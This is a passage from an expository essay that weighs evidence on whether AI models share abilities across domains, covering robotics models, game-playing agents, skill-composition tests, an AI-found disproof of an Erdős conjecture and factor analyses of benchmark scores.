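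A network without any labelled experts can also contain separate specialists. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, imagine joining two networks, each the best at its own task, into a larger one that recognises the type of input and sends it to the right half. The result is technically one model, much like a program that combines AlphaZero's three networks. They argue that today's models are large enough for training to produce such a division without anyone noticing. We therefore can't infer from a model's good performance at two tasks whether it does them in the same way.

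Ding and colleagues identified the 10% of neurons (single units of the network) in each layer of their model that were most active during each kind of task. By their measure of overlap, about 68% of the neurons on the mathematics list were also on the question-answering list, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Creative writing shared between 41% and 46% with each of the other domains. But when they listed the neurons that training had changed most, no two domains shared more than about 32%. The model seems to use many of the same neurons for different kinds of reasoning, while training in each domain mostly changes different ones.

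Shared neurons make a complete hidden separation between domains unlikely. They are much weaker evidence that the domains share any reasoning, because mathematics problems and history questions are both written in sentences, and the shared neurons might only be handling grammar. Similarly, a neuron that responds to dogs in both English and French, or in both photographs and drawings, would show that the model represents dogs in one place, but not whether learning something new about dogs in English improves its answers in French.

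### An experiment to find real sharing

To test whether training in one domain affects another through shared parts of the model, researchers can change those parts and measure both skills. Ding and colleagues did a version of this after question-answering practice had lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points. They undid some of the practice's changes to the weights, in places that both domains used and where their changes conflicted. Undoing changes in 1.3% of the available places recovered a fifth of the loss, and undoing them in 9.8% recovered 57%, with little effect on question answering. At least some of the harm must therefore have passed through parts that both domains use. Nobody has shown in the same way that help passes through them.

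Tables and simulation would be a good pair to test, since Yang and colleagues found that training on one greatly helped with the other. Researchers could find the neurons in a model that are very active in both domains, then train three copies of that model on tables. In the first copy, all the weights could change. In the second, the weights of the shared neurons would stay fixed. In the third, the same number of weights would stay fixed, but in neurons that are active only for tables. Once all three copies were equally good at tables, the researchers would test them on simulation.

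A fourth copy would practise very easy problems in the same format as the table problems. Any improvement it showed in simulation would come from learning how to present an answer or take more care, so the researchers would subtract it from the other three copies' improvements.

If the two domains share a skill, the first and third copies should improve at simulation much more than the second. If all three improve by the same amount, the benefit doesn't depend on the neurons that looked shared. If they improve no more than the fourth copy, the model probably keeps its skills with tables and simulation separate, even if the scores rise together. A network can sometimes learn to work around weights that are held fixed, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with different sets of neurons. They could then try pairs of domains that have less in common, such as tables and creative writing,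 to see how far the sharing extends.

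## Are language, vision, games and robot control merging into one model?

The experiments on transfer compared text-based domains, such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. Picking up a mug is much less like any of these. The evidence for a single general learner would be stronger if one set of weights could learn from writing, pictures, games and robots, and training on each improved performance on the others.

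### Gato

Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network on all four in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). The network, Gato, had 1.2 billion weights and learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

The team turned everything into tokens to train Gato like a language model. They split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and part of the network converted each square into the same kind of list of numbers that represents a word fragment. Button presses were already whole numbers. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as the speed of a joint, they compressed the value into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 steps, and gave each step its own token. During training, Gato received what a player or robot had observed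 and learned to predict the action that followed. In use, Gato produced an action, software carried it out, and the new observation was added to the end of the sequence.

On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway from random play to expert level. The expert was usually a specialist program whose behaviour Gato had learned to copy. Gato did as well as an average person at 23 Atari games, while a similar network trained only on Atari did so at 44. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect this kind of gap if tasks compete for capacity, although Gato was very small by current standards.

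The team also kept four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because Boxing's images look so different from the training data.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Developers now usually start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", with the movements the robot then made. Often a person was steering the robot by remote control. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers hope the model can already recognize apples and bowls, so that it only has to learn how to move from the robot data.

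In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the model write movements as if they were text. Each action was a short string of numbers for the change in the hand's position and angle, how far to open the gripper, and whether to stop. The team divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way along one axis, each step covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a move of 2 centimetres to the right is number 179. The model predicts "179" as it would predict the next word, software converts the number into a distance, and the robot moves. The camera then takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

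Predicting one number at a time is slow. A robot that needs seven numbers fifty times a second needs 350 tokens a second, which is hard for a large model to generate. The start-up Physical Intelligence avoids this in its model π0 by attaching a smaller network, called an action expert, to the vision-language model. The action expert starts with random numbers for the next 50 movements and refines all of them together over a few passes.

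Even this supposedly single model has a separate part for movement, called the action expert. The action expert starts with random weights, so early in training it sends large, unhelpful corrections back to the vision-language model. Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that these corrections damage what the vision-language model already knows. They blocked the corrections and taught that model about movement through tokens instead, and the robots followed instructions better. Robot training can therefore interfere with language, but in this case the developers could prevent much of the harm.

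### Does data from other robots help?

Robot data is scarce, and robots differ in their arms, hands and cameras. If each robot could learn only from its own recordings, developers would have to collect a new dataset for every machine. *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot at many laboratories to test whether robots could learn from one another's recordings.

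For laboratories with little data of their own, a small network trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often on average than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot. For robots with plenty of data, the same small network did worse than one trained on that robot alone. A much larger network, with 55 billion weights, matched or beat the single-robot network. This suggests that the competition Goldfeder and colleagues describe was real, but that extra capacity removed most of it.

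In the most informative test, Google's robot had to perform skills that appeared only in the recordings of a different robot. The model trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model of the same size trained without the other robots' data. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained those skills, success fell to 42.8%, so much of the improvement must have come from those recordings. The other robots' data did not help with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where the two models did about equally well, at 61% and 62%.

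Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested mobile robots on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including stationary arms, laboratory robots and pictures from the web. Removing the data from other types of robots made the mobile robots noticeably worse in new homes. Web data mattered most when the instruction named a kind of object that was missing from the robot data. With about a hundred training homes, the model did about as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home.

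More recent systems also adapt quickly to new bodies. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that Google DeepMind's smallest robot model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even when the robot's shape and sensors are very different. How much of this is transfer depends on how many examples a network would need without the earlier training.

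Most of these numbers come from the companies that built the models. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, DeepMind published task percentages with that release but no independent test results. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) describes independent trials of a version of π0 by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In more than 300 attempts at tasks the researchers chose, the robot got about 42% of the way to finishing on average. Current models are probably better, but that result is far below what a consumer robot would need to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

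### A planner and a mover

Many humanoid robots use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One makes a plan, and the other, a VLA, turns each part of the plan into low-level commands. DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, works out the steps, sends them to the VLA to carry out, and checks whether each has succeeded. Parada says it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

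Google DeepMind (2025) started the previous generation of both models from Gemini, its general-purpose model, and then fine-tuned each on different data to suit its role. The two models share a great deal of background knowledge, but what one learns in fine-tuning doesn't reach the other unless someone transfers it.

DeepMind released its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a trial on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved a lot after a few more weeks of training. The 96% therefore shows how well a general model can do after practising one job, and is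 much weaker evidence of how it would do on its first day in another factory.

Infobae also reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a success rate 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions over more than 200 laboratory tasks. These are relative improvements, so a task whose success rate doubled might have gone from 45% to 90%, or from 5% to 10%.

Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers must choose between maximum accuracy in particular scenarios and being able to do a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Her view is close to that of Goldfeder and colleagues, even though she is trying to build a general model. But Apollo 2 got its accuracy by specialising a broad model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes that broad model as able to control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid.

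### Gemini 4 Argon as operator and coach

Google's leading general model, Gemini 4 Argon, can also control robots without a VLA. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. A camera on the arm's wrist photographs the table, and software adds a grid marked every 2 centimetres and shows where the jaws would close. Argon looks at the picture, writes a command, such as to grasp at a certain point and angle or to move down until the hand touches something, and then checks the next picture. A simple job might take two to four commands, while careful positioning might take up to twenty.

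Argon specifies where the robot should move, and ordinary control software sets the joint angles. People have already converted the camera's view into coordinates that a language model can use. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* describes how the company controlled robots in a similar way with an older general model. The method isn't new, but it shows that knowledge from text and pictures can be useful for physical work once somebody has built the right interface.

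In another of Rao's demonstrations, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to throw drink cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Argon builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises balancing on three legs before the real robot steps on the pedal. Argon had considerable help from its instructions, which were to use an existing skill for moving and grasping, check that the foot was over the pedal, and have two other agents confirm the foot and hand positions. A video of a success also doesn't show how often the robot misses the bin.

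Argon has also taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole in a board, according to the Korean newspaper article *‘공 던지기’ 영상만 보고 휴머노이드 학습시켰다* (곽, 2026). Argon traced the swing of a person's arm in a video, fitted the movement to the robot's joints, measured where the target was and practised throwing in simulation. A DeepMind engineer said it then analysed video of the results, identified what had gone wrong and reduced the error.

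Infobae reports that DeepMind used Argon in a similar way while developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon generated thousands of simulations from a real scene and helped investigate why tasks failed. It also supervises the finished robot's decisions. Because Argon helps make the VLA's training data, what Argon has learned can improve the VLA without the two sharing weights.

Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about objects and space, which Rao says is higher than any other frontier model's score. ERQA tests answers rather than movements, so a high score doesn't show that a model can control a robot well.

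### Playing by sight and playing by code

Video games require perception and action without the expense of broken robots. DeepMind built SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, on Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it can navigate and solve problems in 3D worlds it has never encountered. It sees the same picture as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at the university, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". He noted that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games hadn't succeeded.

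SIMA 2 comes closer to a merger than Argon's robot arm does, because it keeps language and control in one network. The SIMA Team mixed gameplay recordings with Gemini's ordinary kinds of training data so that the model would learn to play without losing its ability to talk and reason (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The need for this mixture suggests that the two kinds of skill don't automatically support each other.

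A team of AI agents used a very different approach to finish Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build things from them. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four Argon agents a newly generated world and the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times.

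The agents never saw the game's picture or pressed a key. Each wrote short programs that ran through Mineflayer, a public software library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. What they achieved drew on three sources:

| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| People | Mineflayer, which reports exactly where blocks and creatures are, even behind solid rock, and plans routes; general instructions to test tools and keep notes; one paragraph stating the goal |
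| Pretraining | A great deal of knowledge about Minecraft and Mineflayer, and the ability to program |
| The run itself | The layout of this world, fixes for faulty tools, 42 reusable helper functions, a division of labour, and rules for fighting the dragon |

Pretraining probably made the largest difference. Scientific American reports that Dreamer, an earlier system that learned Minecraft by trial and error, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. The Argon team had diamonds within two hours. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the run tested whether agents can turn existing knowledge into working programs and teamwork, not whether they can play a game they have never seen.

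The agents still learned some useful things. Nineteen minutes in, one warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts objects and explained how to avoid it. The four agents later wrote 655 programs between them that included a function with the fix. Another agent estimated the location of the underground fortress that leads to the dragon by throwing two magical eyes that fly towards it, recording their paths, and calculating where the lines crossed. The estimate was within 43 metres of the right room.

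The agents were much slower to apply something they probably already knew. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. Guides to the game explain this, so Argon's training text very likely did too. Yet the agents fought for hours before one of them, about 21 hours into the run, pointed this out and realized they could reach the crystals by piling up dirt.

The 27-hour time also depends heavily on the tools. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* mentions a hobby project in which a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon in under four hours, on a harder setting. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, while the Argon team had to write its own. The Argon result comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how often the team would win.

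Argon's agents followed a plan for more than a day, but they relied on software for perception and movement. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. Neither SIMA 2 nor any of the robots discussed here has been shown to pursue a goal through thousands of dependent steps.

### What a true merger would look like

Leading language models therefore mostly don't control robots directly. They either write commands for someone else's control software or send instructions to a separate action model. One possible reason is that language and movement mix badly in one network. Another is that a large model can take seconds to respond, which is too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. UA.News notes that even Gemini Robotics 2.5 has delays because it runs on remote servers. Engineers might keep planning and movement in separate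 models for speed alone, even if one network could learn both jobs well.

Most of the evidence for transfer also concerns transfer to robots. Knowledge from text and pictures helps them, and data from one robot can help another. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about hidden structure, learning to handle objects should also improve how a model reasons about those objects in words, but few experiments have tested this.

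Developers could test for merging by training two copies of the same model, one on robot and game recordings and the other on an equal amount of additional text and video. If the domains have merged, the first copy should control unfamiliar robots from raw camera images about as well as a specialist vision-language-action model, while matching the second copy on ordinary language tasks. It should also do better than the second copy on written questions about balance, friction and force, including questions about objects neither copy saw in training.

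A smaller experiment could test whether a model uses what it learns from text when it controls a robot, and vice versa. Researchers could train the model, using text alone, on the fact that bottles with red caps leak when tilted, then ask it to move one and see whether it keeps the bottle upright. They could also let it practise with a cabinet whose left drawer sticks, clear its context, and ask in writing which drawer needs a harder pull. The same weights would have to handle both the words and the movements, without a separate planner relaying information between them. If the model passed both tests, it would be very hard to explain it as a language model and a robot controller that merely share a network.

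## Can models combine knowledge from separate fields?

A robot told to put an apple in a bowl has to combine what it learned from web pictures with what it learned about movement, but the instruction makes it obvious that both are needed. Designing a honeycomb-inspired dam is harder, because an engineer working on a dam has no obvious reason to think about bees. Most tests of combining knowledge specify what to combine, so they leave out the hardest part, which is recognizing what knowledge is relevant.

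### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine skills in a short piece of writing. The researchers collected 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picked *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model had to write about the topic using all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical argument and some everyday physics. In its answer, a duellist said that his victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, and that only an uneven battlefield could make him lose. When the researchers tried the four-skill test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question.

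There are (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225 ways to choose four skills from 100. With 100 topics, that makes about 392 million possible requests, and it seems unlikely that anyone has written an answer to most of them. But the training text is enormous too. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many passages in it would already answer an average request:

matches per request = *p*<sub>s</sub><sup>*k*</sup> × *p*<sub>t</sub> × *L*

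Here *p*<sub>s</sub> is the average share of passages that show a given skill, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the average share on a given topic, and *L* is the number of sentences in the training text. After dropping 17 common skills, they estimate that *p*<sub>s</sub> is at most 0.0144, *p*<sub>t</sub> at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 50 billion. The table compares the resulting upper limits with GPT-4's scores under their strictest marking.

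| Skills combined | Matches per request, at most | Requests where GPT-4 got full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With four skills, the average request could have had nearly five matching passages, so GPT-4 could in principle have copied all its good answers despite the 3.9 million combinations. With five skills, at most 7 in 100 requests should have had a match, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12 in 100, so at least 5 of those 12 answers must have been new combinations. With six skills, nearly all the answers that got full marks must have been new combinations.

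The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If writers who use one rhetorical device tend to use several, there will be more matches than the formula predicts. The scores come from at most 100 requests for each value of *k*, and GPT-4 was counted as succeeding if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-4 also marked its own answers, although its marks differed from the human markers' average by less than the human markers differed from one another.

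Under the same rules, the older GPT-3.5 got full marks on 40% of two-skill requests, 4% of three-skill requests and none of the four-skill requests. Several models that ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix. A model's scores on separate tests are therefore a poor guide to how well it combines skills.

Yu and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on sample answers could raise a model's score somewhat, so a high score might only reflect practice with particular skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes a later version of the test that checks for this by fine-tuning models on texts that combine up to three skills, then testing them with up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning. If a model improved with those skills too, it would have learned something about combining skills in general.

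All the skills in the original test concern writing and argument, and the prompt names and defines each one. GPT-4's results are good evidence that a model can combine familiar skills in a new way when asked, but the test doesn't measure whether it can work out which skills a problem needs.

### Two facts and a missing middle

A simpler test is to ask a question that requires the model to use one fact to find another. Suppose a model knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono. When asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it can write down Lennon's name and then recall his wife. It often fails if it has to answer immediately. Press and colleagues described this "compositionality gap" in 2023.

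A correct answer is hard to interpret when the people are famous, because a page in the training text may state it directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." For 450 of these pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so the models could learn the task. For another 243, it included only the two separate facts.

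The models recalled the separate facts very well. They usually gave the correct birthplace for Russ's spouse if they first wrote that the spouse was Hay, but without that step they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order of the layers in which a network stores facts. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed sequence, and a given fact seems to sit mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If layer 20 supplies Hay's name and layer 10 holds her birthplace, the model gets the name too late to look up her birthplace. Having the model write the name down solves this, because it then starts again from the first layer with "Hay" in its context.

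But about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, so if order were the only problem, the models would get roughly half the answers right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first fact into early layers and the second into later ones, but the model still couldn't join them.

The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, or when one of them came from pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models can therefore combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, but they do it unreliably. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) describes the gap between knowing two facts and combining them as persistent. It cites studies in which a network correctly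 retrieved the name linking the two facts, but its later layers often didn't use it.

This weakness matters less now that leading models write out long reasoning before they answer. But writing out the reasoning helps only once the model has thought of the first fact it needs. The steps are clear from the wording of a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, whereas the wording of a research problem usually doesn't show which two facts belong together.

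### Number theory in a geometry problem

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface.

A square grid of *n* points with unit spacing has about 2*n* pairs of points at distance 1. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a circle of radius 5 around a grid point passes through 12 grid points. If you shrink the grid until that radius is 1, every point away from the edges has 12 points at unit distance instead of 4. Numbers larger than 25 can give more pairs, but the total still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs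 for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, explain and assess the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The number of partners depends on how these numbers factor into primes, so his construction already used some number theory. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly large number systems, using the same few ordinary primes throughout. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that a suitable infinite sequence exists. Each system provides a high-dimensional pattern of points, which the proof projects onto the plane.

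According to Alon and colleagues, the new step was to let the number systems grow without limit, and most of the tools already existed. Sawin says people could have missed this step because trying a single larger system only gives Erdős's old result again, with no sign that a whole sequence would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using a family of number systems of limited size, but didn't find one. He had thought of letting the size increase, but found the idea intimidating.

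People chose the problem from a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the mathematics in one go. People later improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Others have since translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the original proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

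### How large was the leap?

Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggests a third, to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small, though he thinks an expert might still need more help. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short. He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

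Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they did studying the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to bring such a group together or to look for a counterexample.

Wood's comment makes the result look less ingenious but better evidence for the value of a broad model. The experts on the problem and the experts on the number systems were mostly different people, while the model could draw on both subjects and found the connection itself. Persistence may have mattered as much as breadth, since most of the model's reasoning went into trying to build counterexamples, which few mathematicians would have thought worth their time.

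### Epoch's 68 conjectures and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A single success is little evidence of how often a model can do this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing and no human guidance, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total.

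One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra showed that it need not be, by constructing sets from a sequence of matrices (tables of numbers). It succeeded in two of four attempts, both of which cost more than $300. Bloom then found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular patterns of points.

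This is a modest example of combining fields, since matrices are a standard tool in most of mathematics. Astra's disproof of another conjecture, about colouring networks of points, used an elementary argument. Erdős's prizes and Bloom's list reward difficulty, and a difficult problem may not need a second field, so the number of open problems a model solves is a poor measure of how well it combines fields.

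Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them suggested a method.

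The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). OpenAI published about half the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from. Experts would have to trace each paper's sources, as Alon and colleagues did for one proof, to learn much from the manuscripts about whether models combine knowledge from separate fields.

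### Were the links already in the literature?

Sceptics have good reason to ask whether models can combine knowledge from separate fields. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he himself hadn't known about.

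Nobody has found an earlier disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, but the model may have extended a known link between number theory and geometry instead of discovering one. Mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres efficiently. Alon and colleagues point out, however, that codes and sphere packing are naturally high-dimensional problems, whereas the unit-distance conjecture concerns the plane.

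Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Adamczewski and Bloom still list the whole-number version as open. Number theorists would probably have tried the method there sooner if they had already known it worked in such settings, which suggests that experts hadn't fully understood the link.

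Testing AI systems on problems with unpublished solutions can rule out copying. A project called First Proof gives them research problems whose authors have solved them but never released the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, 7 of the 10 problems had at least one submission that passed expert review. This doesn't rule out the weaker objection, because the literature may still contain the connection a solution needs.

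A stricter test would use unpublished solutions that bring a method from one field into another. Researchers would first search the model's training text and discard any problem if a document already applied the method to something similar. They would then give the model each half of the solution as a separate exercise, to check that it had the necessary knowledge. Finally, they would give the whole problem to fresh copies of the model, telling only some which second field to use. If only the copies with the hint succeeded, the model could use the connection between the fields but not find it without help.

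To check whether the second field was necessary, researchers could train two small models on the same text, but leave that field out of one model's training. If both solved the problem equally often, the solution didn't depend on combining the fields. The researchers would also have to publish every failed attempt, because a model that tries thousands of unlikely connections will occasionally find one that works. Wood warns that OpenAI's result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong.

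## Do AI abilities rise together?

A model that combines number theory and geometry has to be good at both. The leading models usually are, and they tend to be good at coding, chemistry and law as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect much of this to come from a shared ability. But developers might be spending heavily to improve performance in each subject separately, then releasing the results in one model.

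Researchers have looked for a shared ability in AI models using factor analysis, which psychologists use on mental tests and biologists have used on mice. Each model is treated as a person or mouse would be, and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) is treated as a test.

### One factor or three

Ryan Burnell's team made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), and Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a method closely related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores capturing the most variation.

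| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's team | 29 | Tasks from a collection called HELM | 33% of the shared variation, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

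Burnell's three factors were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). They conflict with a single factor less than they seem to, because they were correlated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a model that was good at one was often good at the others. The three-factor model also fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, as Burnell's team expected with so few language models. However, the team also found that extra training in following instructions went with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which is evidence against abilities rising together.

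Ilić and Gignac found a single factor. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call it "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The result also depends on which tests a study includes. All ten tests in the 156-model study had loadings above 0.76, which might mean that models have one main ability, or that the ten tests measure mostly the same thing. The study draws the second conclusion. *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and findings of three partly to tests that cover too little of what AI systems can do.

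### Old models, new models and money

Epoch AI found that its benchmarks mostly rank AI models in a similar order, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. But mixing old and new models in a sample can produce a strong correlation, just as height would correlate strongly with vocabulary in a sample of toddlers, schoolchildren and adults. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would come out in the same order on almost any test.

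Krakauer therefore also analysed models from different periods separately on four tests. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer suggests that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, separated depth of search from breadth of recall. That may be true, but four models are far too few to show it, as Krakauer accepts. Even if four models' scores on four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain around 60% of the variation on average.

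A strong factor could appear even if models had no shared ability at all. Suppose that coding and translation have nothing in common, and that a developer with more money simply buys more training in both. Twelve models might then get these scores:

| Developer's budget | Coding and translation scores of its four models |
|---|---|
| Small | 10 and 10, 10 and 30, 30 and 10, 30 and 30 |
| Medium | 40 and 40, 40 and 60, 60 and 40, 60 and 60 |
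| Large | 70 and 70, 70 and 90, 90 and 70, 90 and 90 |

Within any row, you can't predict a model's translation score from its coding score. Across all twelve models, budgets account for 600 of the 700 units of variance in each score, so the correlation between the two scores is 600/700, or 0.86. The first component explains (1 + 0.86)/2, or 93%, of the variation. With ten unrelated skills of this kind, it would explain about 87%, which is more than the 75% in the 156-model study. The common cause in this example is the developer's money, and giving a model more practice at coding would not improve its translation.

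Comparing only models with the same budget would help, but it could make abilities look less related than they are. A developer who spends more on coding has less left for translation, and this trade-off could hide an ability that the two share.

### Epoch's index and what it leaves over

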